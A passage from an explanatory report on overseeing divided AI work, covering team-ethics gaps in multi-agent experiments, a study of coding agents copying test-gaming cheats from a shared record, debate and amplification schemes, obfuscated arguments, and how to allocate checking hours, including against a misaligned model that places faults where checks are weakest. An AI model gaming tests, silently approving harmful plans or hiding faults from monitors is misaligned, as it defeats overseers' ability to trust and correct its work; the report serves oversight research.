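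The transcripts suggest that this happened because a manager divided the task into narrow parts, and any constraint the manager left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue did not. For the news recommender, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, but most teams used the predictions alone.

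This is a decomposition fault, like the missing requirements on Voyager and Galileo. Checking each agent's work against its brief would not reveal it.

The agents could also check each other's work, but this did little good. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored agents who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the ranking agent to approve it. The ranking agent had developed a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work, and the researchers found that adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

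These explanations come from reading transcripts. A more direct test would be to write the ethical constraints into every agent's instructions and see whether the gap closes.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

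Other experiments in the study suggest that agents seem to behave worse in groups mostly because of the information they receive. The instructions for teams said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same statement to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, 84 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. A single agent with a log of its own work could therefore have nearly the same problem.

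The label "accepted" meant that the code had passed the automatic checker's tests, but many agents took it as a sign that the method was allowed, much as Spark misread the file size of −1 that HDFS passed to it. Some agents cited the label as their reason for copying. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

Rejecting faulty work also does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still copy it. When no honest solution could pass a test, agents could learn from the record how to cheat, and some copied cheats that had not been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw this work in the record went on to cheat.

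Warnings from honest agents helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was labeled "accepted".

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled previous work from six others. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in these networks and in most of the other experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

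### Whether newer models avoid these failures

Format errors seem to become rarer as models improve, while lost constraints and copied cheats persist in some recent models but not others. The evidence is thin. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limitations of AI agents, and only two were mainly about coordination between agents.

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14. A better model can therefore make a team more ethical but still leave it less ethical than a single agent.

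With OpenAI's models, there was little or no gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, but this is not clearly good news. With GPT-4.1, even single agents scored low on ethics. Teams using GPT-5-mini were much less effective than single agents because the model often failed to follow instructions, such as how to format emails.

In Vaid's experiments with more recent models, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share of gpt-5.6-terra agents that cheated from 17 to 58 percent, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not all Anthropic models are this resistant. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

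The *CooperBench* figures on conflicts between agents that edit the same code are for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the best models. Newer models may do better in pairs, but they may also do better alone, and how much performance is lost by dividing the work depends on the difference between the two.

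## Alignment schemes that divide a task, and what tests of them show

Decomposition-based oversight divides work so that people can check it, whereas the teams of agents in these experiments divided work to get it done. The proposed schemes differ in who checks the parts and who, if anyone, checks how they fit together.

### How the schemes divide and check work

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem together even if each sees only a small fragment of it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which uses this idea to train a model. A person answers a question with the help of the current model *M*, for instance by passing it sub-questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this combination Amp(*M*). The model then learns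 to imitate Amp(*M*), and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes described the result as a model that imitates an ever deeper tree of helpers. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on algorithmic problems.

In *process supervision*, a model learns either by imitating human reasoning steps or by earning rewards for steps that people endorse (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, *Iterated Decomposition*, 2023). The usual alternative, rewarding only the final answer, can teach a model to give answers that merely look good. But checking the steps is of little use if the answer doesn't depend on them, and a model may write out one line of reasoning while reaching its answer in another way. One safeguard is to pass only the written result of each step to a separate call of the model, so that the answer has to depend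 on it.

In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has made a large change to a program. Its opponent says that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge now only has to check which version is installed. The fault lies at an interface, and the debate reaches it because the opponent, unlike the judge, has examined the whole program.

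| Scheme | What is divided | Who checks the parts | Who checks the joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A question, into sub-questions | The person who uses the answers, if anyone | Nobody else: the same person does the joining |
| Recursive summarisation | A book, into passages | Someone who sees one passage and some earlier summaries | Someone who sees the summaries but not the book |
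| Process supervision | Reasoning, into steps | Someone who judges each step | Nobody, unless the joining is itself a step |
| Debate | A claim, into subclaims | The opponent, and a person at the end | The opponent, or a fixed rule in the formal versions |

### One book through the tree

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of recursive summarisation at OpenAI. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20 summaries, and repeated the process until one remained. The model learned from example summaries that people wrote and from their comparisons of its own attempts at each level.

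If one sister is plainly the speaker in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* and the summary names another, that is a component fault, and someone with the passage in front of them can see the mistake. The people who judged the summaries reported confusion between characters more than any other problem.

One interface fault arose in a passage where someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A checker who sees only the passage may well approve that summary. At the next level, checkers are told to compare the new summary with the summaries it was made from, not with the book. A summary that repeats the proposal would therefore be rated well, unless another summary contradicted it.

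The division itself causes the error if a book builds up resentment through small details, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Every chapter summary can then be accurate while the summary of the whole book misses a main theme. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, because a detail may turn out to matter only 200 pages later. When the model summarised a passage, it saw the earlier summaries but not the later ones.

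To test the result, Wu and colleagues had people read 40 new books and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. The ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks in the tree. They attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. But the standard also changed, since these raters had read the book, while the others judged each summary only against its input. One would expect this gap if each check missed errors already present in the input.

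Checking also became less reliable with poor input. Raters agreed with one another less often when they found the summaries they worked from less coherent. But better parts did help, since more training on the passages generally improved the ratings one level up.

Dividing the work saved a lot of human effort, since reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. Division was also necessary because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, a few pages, at a time. Newer models can read an entire novel at once, so they don't need it divided, but a person who wants to check their summary still has to spend over 12 hours reading the book.

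### Judges who each saw one step

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested factored cognition with people instead of models. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step. Some decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others checked how the pieces were joined, by deciding whether the subclaims, if true, established the main claim. The scheme accepted a claim only if every step passed.

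It did only moderately well on 49 such arguments. With the settings Ought used to analyse the mistakes, it accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Settings chosen afterwards to keep out false claims raised accuracy to 69 percent, compared with 65 percent when judges saw the main claim with quotations and no subclaims. Ought does not consider the four-point difference established.

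An argument passed only if judges approved every step, and the arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges had an 85 percent chance of approving each sound step, independent of the other steps, they would approve a sound argument of that length only about half the time. That alone could account for the rejected true claims, although Ought also found that many of them were ambiguous or badly argued.

The accepted false claims are more relevant to oversight. One was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges who checked whether the claim followed from the subclaims had all they needed to see that it didn't, but they missed this. The second expert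 could not point out the error because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is absent.

In another case, the judges had no such chance. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that the characters were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. Ought does not report how many of these oversights were about how the subclaims were joined and how many were about a single subclaim.

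### Tracing wrong answers to a step

Three years later, Reppert and colleagues, also at Ought, divided a task to find out where a model went wrong. One of their programs read reports of medical trials and described how well each group of patients had kept to its treatment. The program first selected the most relevant paragraph, and a language model then wrote an answer based on it.

The program was right for 53 percent of 135 groups. In 80 percent of the errors, it answered that the report did not mention the matter when it did, and all 51 of these errors began in the first step, which had picked the wrong paragraph. But this count overstates how concentrated the errors were in that step. When the researchers supplied perfect selections, accuracy rose only to 77 percent, so about 31 of the original 63 or so errors remained. In many of the 51 cases, the second step would probably have failed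 too, but the first failure hid this, much as the format errors in the Mars Climate Orbiter's files had hidden the wrong units.

Some of the second step's errors arose because a paragraph made no sense without its surroundings. More often, the model had no guidance on how much detail to give. If a report called adherence "generally good" and then gave figures, the model might leave out the figures. Both faults lie in how a step fits with another step or with the needs of the person who will use the answer. Accuracy was 61 percent with a better method of selection, and reached 70 percent when the researchers also showed the model examples of good answers. Adding a further step to the program did not help. Accuracy was 54 percent whether that step discarded unnecessary paragraphs or added missing context to each paragraph.

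The model, text-davinci-002, is long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest. The method also depended on having the right answers, which the developers used to decide which cases to investigate. Overseers of a very capable AI would often not have those answers.

### Checking programs one function at a time

A more recent paper, Li and Song's *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), directly compares divided and undivided checking. Its system, NLForge, checks C programs for memory errors, such as the use of memory the program has already released. A model starts with the functions that call no others and writes a contract for each, summarizing in ordinary language what the function requires and guarantees. It then works upwards, checking each function against the contracts of the functions it calls. For comparison, the same models also checked each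 program whole.

The table totals the results for about 2,550 test cases. The paper uses "positive" inconsistently. In the table, a positive is a reported bug, as in the paper's scoring rule and discussion.

| Model | False alarms: whole program | False alarms: by function | Missed bugs: whole program | Missed bugs: by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |
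| Qwen3.5-27B | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |

Dividing the programs mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. Gemini raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs, and its total mistakes fell from 555 to 477. Qwen and Claude missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms, and their totals rose.

The effect depended on the programs as well as the model. Claude's false alarms fell from 153 to 96 on simple, artificial tests but rose from 110 to 206 on programs with linked data structures, where safety often depends on what several functions do to the same memory. On the third set, which included real software with complicated control flow, all three models missed fewer bugs when they worked function by function. Li and Song warn that a summary that omits a condition can cause errors in every check above it, but they did not trace the false alarms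 to particular summaries.

Models can also divide a task badly. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined models that were supposed to send each item on a list to a separate helper. GPT-5 put several items into one request in 3.2 percent of its calls when it could choose whether to delegate, and in 0.9 percent when it had to. These rates are low, but a list is about as easy to divide as a task can be. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that on harder tasks, subtasks can lose context or be underspecified, and that there have been few practical tests of oversight by division or debate.

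### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In all of these tests, someone who knew the right answer could eventually find the fault. In 2020, Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse problem, *obfuscated arguments*, which had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion so that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can say where.

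Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose an AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest AI divides the possible values of the smaller factor into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest opponent has to challenge one of them but can only guess which is false. The dishonest AI then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on. If each range is equally likely to contain the factor, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly three rounds in a row.

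Spot checks don't help either. If 1 step in 1,000 is false, someone who checks 100 steps at random will miss it nine times out of ten and see exactly what they would see in a sound argument. The error is in a single component, but checking that component would take more computing power than anybody has. Iterated amplification has the same weakness if the model cannot reliably answer some of the person's sub-questions.

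One way to avoid this problem is to have the AI write down its entire argument in a form that people can check. Brown-Cohen and others proposed a debate of this kind in 2024, but it gives up debate's main advantage, that the judge has to look at only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer proposal, one AI, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the *estimator*, states how likely each is to be true. The opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim. The prover then says whether a probability is too high or too low and chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover earns a reward only for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

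In the example of the prime number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate of 90 percent was off by only 10 points. If the prover repeats the trick, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. A prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot show that the estimates are wrong, and so scores almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing, on average, to any dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's.

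An honest prover can win too, but only if it can answer every subclaim it puts forward and there is a fixed rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The theorem therefore assumes that answers are combined correctly. Combining them was one of the things that went wrong in Ought's experiment.

The most restrictive assumption is *stability*. A step is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing the majority would require changing the results of a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all *q* subclaims to be true, changing any one of them can reverse it, so ρ equals *q*. The method saves a lot of work only if ρ is much smaller than *q*. It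 therefore suits conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction, or spacecraft that a single wrong unit can destroy. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones but makes the protocol less useful.

Each step must also have few subclaims. The estimator has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and the bound on its effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The combinations matter because uncertain answers are often related, for example when several experiments share the same flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight schemes do not handle such correlations well enough when they recombine the parts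 of a safety assessment.

### Proofs that software checks

The first version of the main theorem about prover-estimator debate was wrong because it relied on a faulty definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the mistake. Mathematicians increasingly use software to catch such errors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a program checks every step of a *formal proof*, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

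Lean is the best-known program of this kind in the recent work on AI proofs. A long Lean proof consists of many smaller results, and Lean checks that other parts of the proof use each result exactly as stated. An obfuscated argument would fail because Lean requires a proof that each range contains no factor, so nobody has to guess which proof is missing. People therefore don't need to understand every part. The presentation *Lean* recounts how Johan Commelin's team verified a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze "without fully understanding it".

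People still have to check that the final statement and the definitions it uses mean what they think. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company's GPT-6 Astra model took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument in Lean, and anyone can now repeat the check. The proof settles statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so Hales lists the result as "forced blowup". It does not cover a fluid with no outside force, and checking the proof in Lean would not correct a reader who thought it did.

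A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds, since Lean checked a complete proof of it. But an AI writing a proof for Lean can depart from the original argument, so Lean's acceptance of the new proof does not show that the original was correct. Such a mismatch is an interface fault that matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or build on its methods, and no software checks whether the two proofs correspond.

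How much of the work the formal part covers also matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45 percent came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been dropped from the collection because of a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code. The post recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, partly because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through and partly because an AI may look for ways to satisfy the checker without proving the theorem. For many of the papers, nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

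## Where oversight effort should go

Overseers have limited time, so they should spend each hour where it prevents the most harm. The harm prevented is the number of remaining faults, times the harm each would do, times the chance of finding a given fault in that hour. The share of faults at interfaces helps estimate only the number of remaining faults.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives a formula for a naval search along a random path. The search finds its target within *x* hours with probability 1 − e^(−*kx*), where *k* is smaller when the area is larger or the target is harder to see. Each additional hour adds less to this probability because the path increasingly crosses water already searched. If checking for faults works the same way, each hour finds the same fraction of the faults that remain, or about 9.5 percent when *k* is 0.1.

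Let *H*₁ be the harm one would expect from interface faults if nobody checked for them, and *H*₂ the same for component faults. After *x*₁ hours on interfaces and *x*₂ on components, the expected harm is *H*₁e^(−*kx*₁) + *H*₂e^(−*kx*₂). The next hour on interfaces prevents harm at a rate of *kH*₁e^(−*kx*₁), and the next hour on components at a rate of *kH*₂e^(−*kx*₂). If one rate were higher, moving some time there would help, so the best division makes them equal:

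*x*₁ − *x*₂ = ln(*H*₁/*H*₂) / *k*

If the total hours are fewer than this difference, they should all go to the place with more expected harm. Engler adds that Bernard Koopman, who developed the theory for the US Navy in the 1940s, found no advantage in planning all the hours at once. An overseer can therefore decide hour by hour, and adjust the plan if the estimates of *H* or *k* turn out to be wrong.

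### Four worked cases

Interface faults took 56 percent of the repair effort in Perry and Stieg's survey, which did not measure harm. If repair effort stands in for harm and *k* = 0.1, interfaces get ln(56/44)/0.1, or 2.4, more hours than components. Out of 40 hours, that is about 21 for interfaces and 19 for components. This split leaves 13.4 percent of the original harm, barely less than the 13.5 percent that an even split would leave. Spending 30 of the 40 hours on interfaces would leave 19 percent.

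These data alone therefore do not justify moving most of the effort to interfaces. Spending 30 of the 40 hours on interfaces would be right only if they accounted for about 7.4 times as much expected harm as components. That is possible, because repair effort is a poor measure of harm. For example, the units fault that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter needed only a conversion factor to fix.

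Because the formula uses a logarithm, even large differences between published interface shares change the allocation by fairly few hours. If every fault did equal harm, interfaces would get 12 of the 40 hours based on the 17.5 percent share from the Ada projects, and 24 based on the 68 percent share from the earlier AT&T analysis.

The table shows the same calculation for other conditions and for a shorter check. "Components checked" means earlier checks removed 80 percent of the harm from component faults. "Interface faults harder to find" means *k* is 0.05 for interfaces and still 0.1 for components.

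| Case | 10 hours: interfaces / components | 40 hours: interfaces / components |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and Stieg's split of repair effort | 6 / 4 | 21 / 19 |
| Components checked | 10 / 0 | 29 / 11 |
| Interface faults harder to find | 4 / 6 | 24 / 16 |
| Both | 10 / 0 | 34 / 6 |

Earlier component checks make the biggest difference. But the 56 percent already partly reflects AT&T's own reviews and unit tests, so the larger shift to interfaces applies only if a team has checked its components more thoroughly than AT&T had.

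If interface faults are harder to find than component faults, the best way to divide checking time depends on how long the check is. In a short check, components get most of the time because an hour spent on them finds more faults. The easy component faults run out in a longer check, and on these numbers interfaces get most of the time once the check exceeds about 18 hours.

Whether interface faults are harder to find depends on the method. Perry and Stieg's respondents rated them about as hard to find as other faults on average, but they were judging the difficulty of reproducing a failure and locating its cause, not how likely a reviewer was to notice a fault. Difficulty also varied widely among the 22 fault types. Race conditions were the hardest, with only 12 percent easy to find, compared with 78 percent of unexpected dependencies. In Basili and Selby's experiment, functional testers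 found 31 percent of interface faults and roughly 70 percent of the others, which would make *k* about a third as large for interface faults. For code readers, it would be about three quarters as large, so changing the method may help more than adding hours.

### Six tasks for overseers

Someone with 21 hours for oversight needs a more specific instruction than "interfaces." The evidence points to six tasks, shown here with the swimming-pool report as an example.

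| Task | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the division before work starts | Would the five chapters together settle whether to build? | People, with AI looking for gaps |
| Write and check contracts | Does "visits" mean the same to both authors? | People settle the meaning, AI and ordinary software check compliance |
| Test pairs that exchange data | If attendance doubles, do running costs respond sensibly? | Mostly AI and ordinary software |
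| Look for unassigned work | Who is allowing for inflation? | People list what is needed, AI matches it to the chapters |
| Judge the assembled result | Can the town afford this pool? | People, with AI gathering evidence |
| Sample components | Are the sums in the construction chapter right? | Mostly AI, with people rechecking some |

Reviewing how the work is divided matters because checking the parts later cannot reveal a part that nobody planned. In the audit of the math problems that models failed even with help, half the failures came from a missing step in the plan. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) divided a tax calculation among AI workers, but the specification left out an invoice detail that the last worker needed. That worker received it only if an earlier one happened to pass it on. Santos fixed the specification with a rule that others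 could use, which is that a worker's inputs must include everything it needs to produce its promised output. Software can check this rule, but only people can judge whether the promised outputs add up to what they wanted.

It is uncertain how well people review plans for long tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check the work afterwards.

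The best evidence for contracts comes from hospitals, where medical errors fell 23 percent after the introduction of I-PASS, a structured handover method. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding project in which the agents had no complete shared contract. Some agents wrote the program while others wrote its tests, and the first test of the combined work produced nine failures.

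Finished code may depart from the agreed contract, so agreement alone is not enough. In the system that *AECP* (2026) proposes, one agent declares an interface, others start building on it, and a program later compares the finished code with the declaration. If the interface changes, the system makes the agents that depend on it review the new version. This might have helped on the Orbiter, where nobody told the navigators about the cancelled daily turn. The comparison catches mismatched names and parameters, but not a number in the wrong unit unless the contract includes units. *ECM Contracts* (2026) tests whether richer contracts would have predicted integration failures documented by others, and describes its results as moderate.

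Tests of pairs should concentrate on cases where one piece changes something the other relies on. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, ran the same tests on each of two code changes alone and then on both together, and counted only the failures that the combination introduced. In tasks they built from the web framework Django's code to contain such conflicts, the changes interfered in 97 percent of runs. A message describing the other agent's completed change resolved the interference in 82 percent of the runs. But in 834 runs on 417 real pairs of Django changes, they found one case of interference.

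The real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed most conflicts. Testing every pair of reviewed changes would still waste a lot of time. The write-and-read test of Spark and Hive was better targeted because that pair of systems had a record of failures. AI models and ordinary software suit this work because they can run the same test many times.

Overseers have to keep looking for unassigned work after the project starts, because the need for coordination changes from month to month. They can list the requirements for the whole, including constraints such as safety and honesty, and ask which component is responsible for each one. AI can match requirements to components, but it may not know which requirements belong on the list, just as the AI reviewers of instruction files lacked knowledge that developers had never written down.

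In a small test, checking the assembled result against the overall aim helped ChatDev, a simulated software company. The check has to cover everything the user will receive. In another case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, four agents wrote separate modules, and the main agent tested the combined program's normal output but not its error messages, although it knew they had changed.

AI reviewers can screen an assembled program for defects, but people still have to sort through their suggestions. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6 percent of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 percent of those from human reviewers. Developers may reject good suggestions and accept bad ones, so these rates don't measure correctness.

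Reviewers can no longer read every component, so they need to sample. In the survey reported by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents. Reviewers can focus the sample on changes likely to take the most effort to review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ranked 33,707 changes by agents using simple cues, such as change size and file types. Reviewing the top 20 percent would have covered 69 percent of the changes that took the most effort, about three and a half times as many as a random sample of the same size. But changes that take more effort to review don't necessarily have more faults, and a model could learn to avoid selection by keeping its changes small, so part of the sample should be random.

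### Faults that a model places deliberately

The strongest reason to distrust all these calculations is that they rely on records of accidental faults. A misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with those of its overseers, could place a fault where it predicts the check will be weakest. How often people made mistakes there in the past would then be irrelevant.

Suppose a fault would do equal harm at an interface or in a component, *k* is 0.1 for both, and past projects had four interface faults for every component fault. If faults are accidental, the best division of 40 hours is 27 for interfaces and 13 for components. A fault then has a 7 percent chance of escaping detection at an interface and a 27 percent chance in a component, so a model that knows the plan and wants to hide a fault will put it in a component. Moving hours from interfaces to components makes that choice less attractive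 until each gets 20 hours, when a fault has a 13.5 percent chance of escaping in either place. Moving more time would make interfaces the better place to hide a fault. The best defence against deliberate faults therefore makes detection equally likely in both places, whatever the past shares were.

Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, proves that for any number of places, the searcher should give each place time in proportion to 1/*k*, so places that are harder to search get more. This can reverse the advice for accidental faults. In the case with harder interface faults and only 10 hours, interfaces got about 4 hours, but against a deliberate fault they should get about 7. If a fault would do more harm in some places than in others, the searcher should equalise the harm times the chance of escape across places.

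Earlier checks may also provide less assurance if a model designs faults to pass them. In the case where components had already passed a check, they got 11 of the next 40 hours of checking. A component fault designed to pass the first check would have a 34 percent chance of going undetected in those 11 hours.

A model may learn where the checks are and adapt. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) analyses a defender whose opponent can see the defences, and finds that protecting one location makes attacks on others more likely. Better contract checks could likewise lead a model to put deliberate faults in components instead of interfaces.

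Spreading the effort works if returns diminish, as they do in the formula. But a reviewer may need many hours to understand a component before finding anything in it. Suppose 40 hours on one place finds a fault there 90 percent of the time, while 20 hours finds it only 20 percent of the time. Splitting the 40 hours between two places then catches 20 percent of faults, but spending them all on one place chosen at random catches 45 percent. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a general result of this kind by Avenhaus and Kilgour, for an inspector who must watch two parties. The choice must be unpredictable, or the model will put the fault in the other place.

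No division of hours helps much if one place is almost impossible to search, as in an obfuscated argument. With *k* = 0.001 in one place and 0.1 in another, a deliberate fault escapes 96 percent of the time even if 40 hours of checking are divided in the best way. Overseers would do better to demand the work in a form they can check, or not rely on it.

An overseer can guard against deliberate faults without losing much protection against accidents. The first worked case gave interfaces 21 hours and components 19, which leaves a fault a 12 or 15 percent chance of escaping detection. When the two aims conflict more, an overseer could first guarantee a minimum chance of detection everywhere, then spend the remaining hours where accidents are likely to do the most harm.

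### When people cannot judge the whole

Several of the six tasks require people to consider the whole, but the work was divided because they couldn't do that. Recent studies of people who supervise coding agents make this a serious concern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55 percent of developers found it difficult to review large or multi-file changes, and 51 percent found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

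Checking an agent's work can give a false impression of effective oversight. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to notice a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on all the tasks, although their success at detecting defects varied greatly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents can make people worse at it, and that designers rarely ask whether effective oversight of a system is possible.

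However, answering a question about the whole does not always require reading all of it. The navigators could have compared the Orbiter's thruster figures with those from the software on board. A council member can follow one attendance figure through the pool report to the recommendation. Before starting, an overseer can write down what evidence would reveal a particular fault, then check whether the planned tests would produce it. This directly addresses the failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, though the study did not test it as a remedy.

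Other judgements are harder to split into pieces. Nobody can tell from a few passages whether a summary has missed a novel's main theme. If reading the whole is slow but possible, people can do it for a random sample of finished jobs and use the results to estimate what the quicker checks miss. If nobody can judge even one finished job, the estimates of *H* and *k* have no basis, and nobody can use the allocation rule to show that the work is safe to use.

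### How finely to divide the work

Smaller pieces are easier to check, but dividing the work further adds interfaces. Suppose a job has 20 faults inside its pieces, and checkers miss 1/*n* of them when the job is split into *n* equal pieces. Each interface adds 0.2 faults on average, all of which the checkers miss. If the pieces form a chain, the expected number of missed faults is 20/*n* + 0.2(*n* − 1), which is lowest at 10 pieces, where it is 3.8. If every pair of pieces shares an interface, the lowest expected number is 6, at 5 pieces. These numbers are invented, but the best piece size will generally depend on how closely the pieces are connected.

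Santos tested this trade-off on value-added tax for sales between countries. Each case required five decisions: the kind of goods or services, which country's rules applied, the rate, any exemption, and whether the seller or the customer had to account for the tax. Santos varied only the number of AI workers that shared these decisions, keeping the model and tools the same. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times. In a separate trial, Santos replaced one worker's record with a wrong one in the correct format.

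| Workers | Right answers | Failures that began at the last decision | Right answers after a wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 33 of 56 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 19 of 34 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 17 of 34 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 39 of 46 | 31% |

Two or three workers did best. With five, most failures began at the last decision, which depends on all the others. But a single worker also failed there 33 times, so the last decision may be hard in itself. The advantage of two or three workers over five was too uncertain to meet the standard Santos had set in advance.

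The wrong record did clearer damage. Automatic checks of format and consistency usually missed it, and the loss was 31.5 points with one worker and 46 to 48.5 points with more. Later workers treated a record that had passed the checks as true. Dividing the work therefore made the system more vulnerable to plausible errors, and a deliberate fault would also look plausible.

Very fine division can still work in the right conditions, as Meyerson and colleagues showed with the Towers of Hanoi. Their formula implies that giving each call of the model 1,000 moves instead of one would have cost more than 10,000 times as much at an error rate of 1 percent per move, because the voting needs several calls to produce the same faultless sequence. But they supplied the strategy and the division into moves in advance, and each call received everything it needed: the strategy, the positions of the disks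 and the previous move. Most large projects have neither a known division nor such simple interfaces between the pieces.

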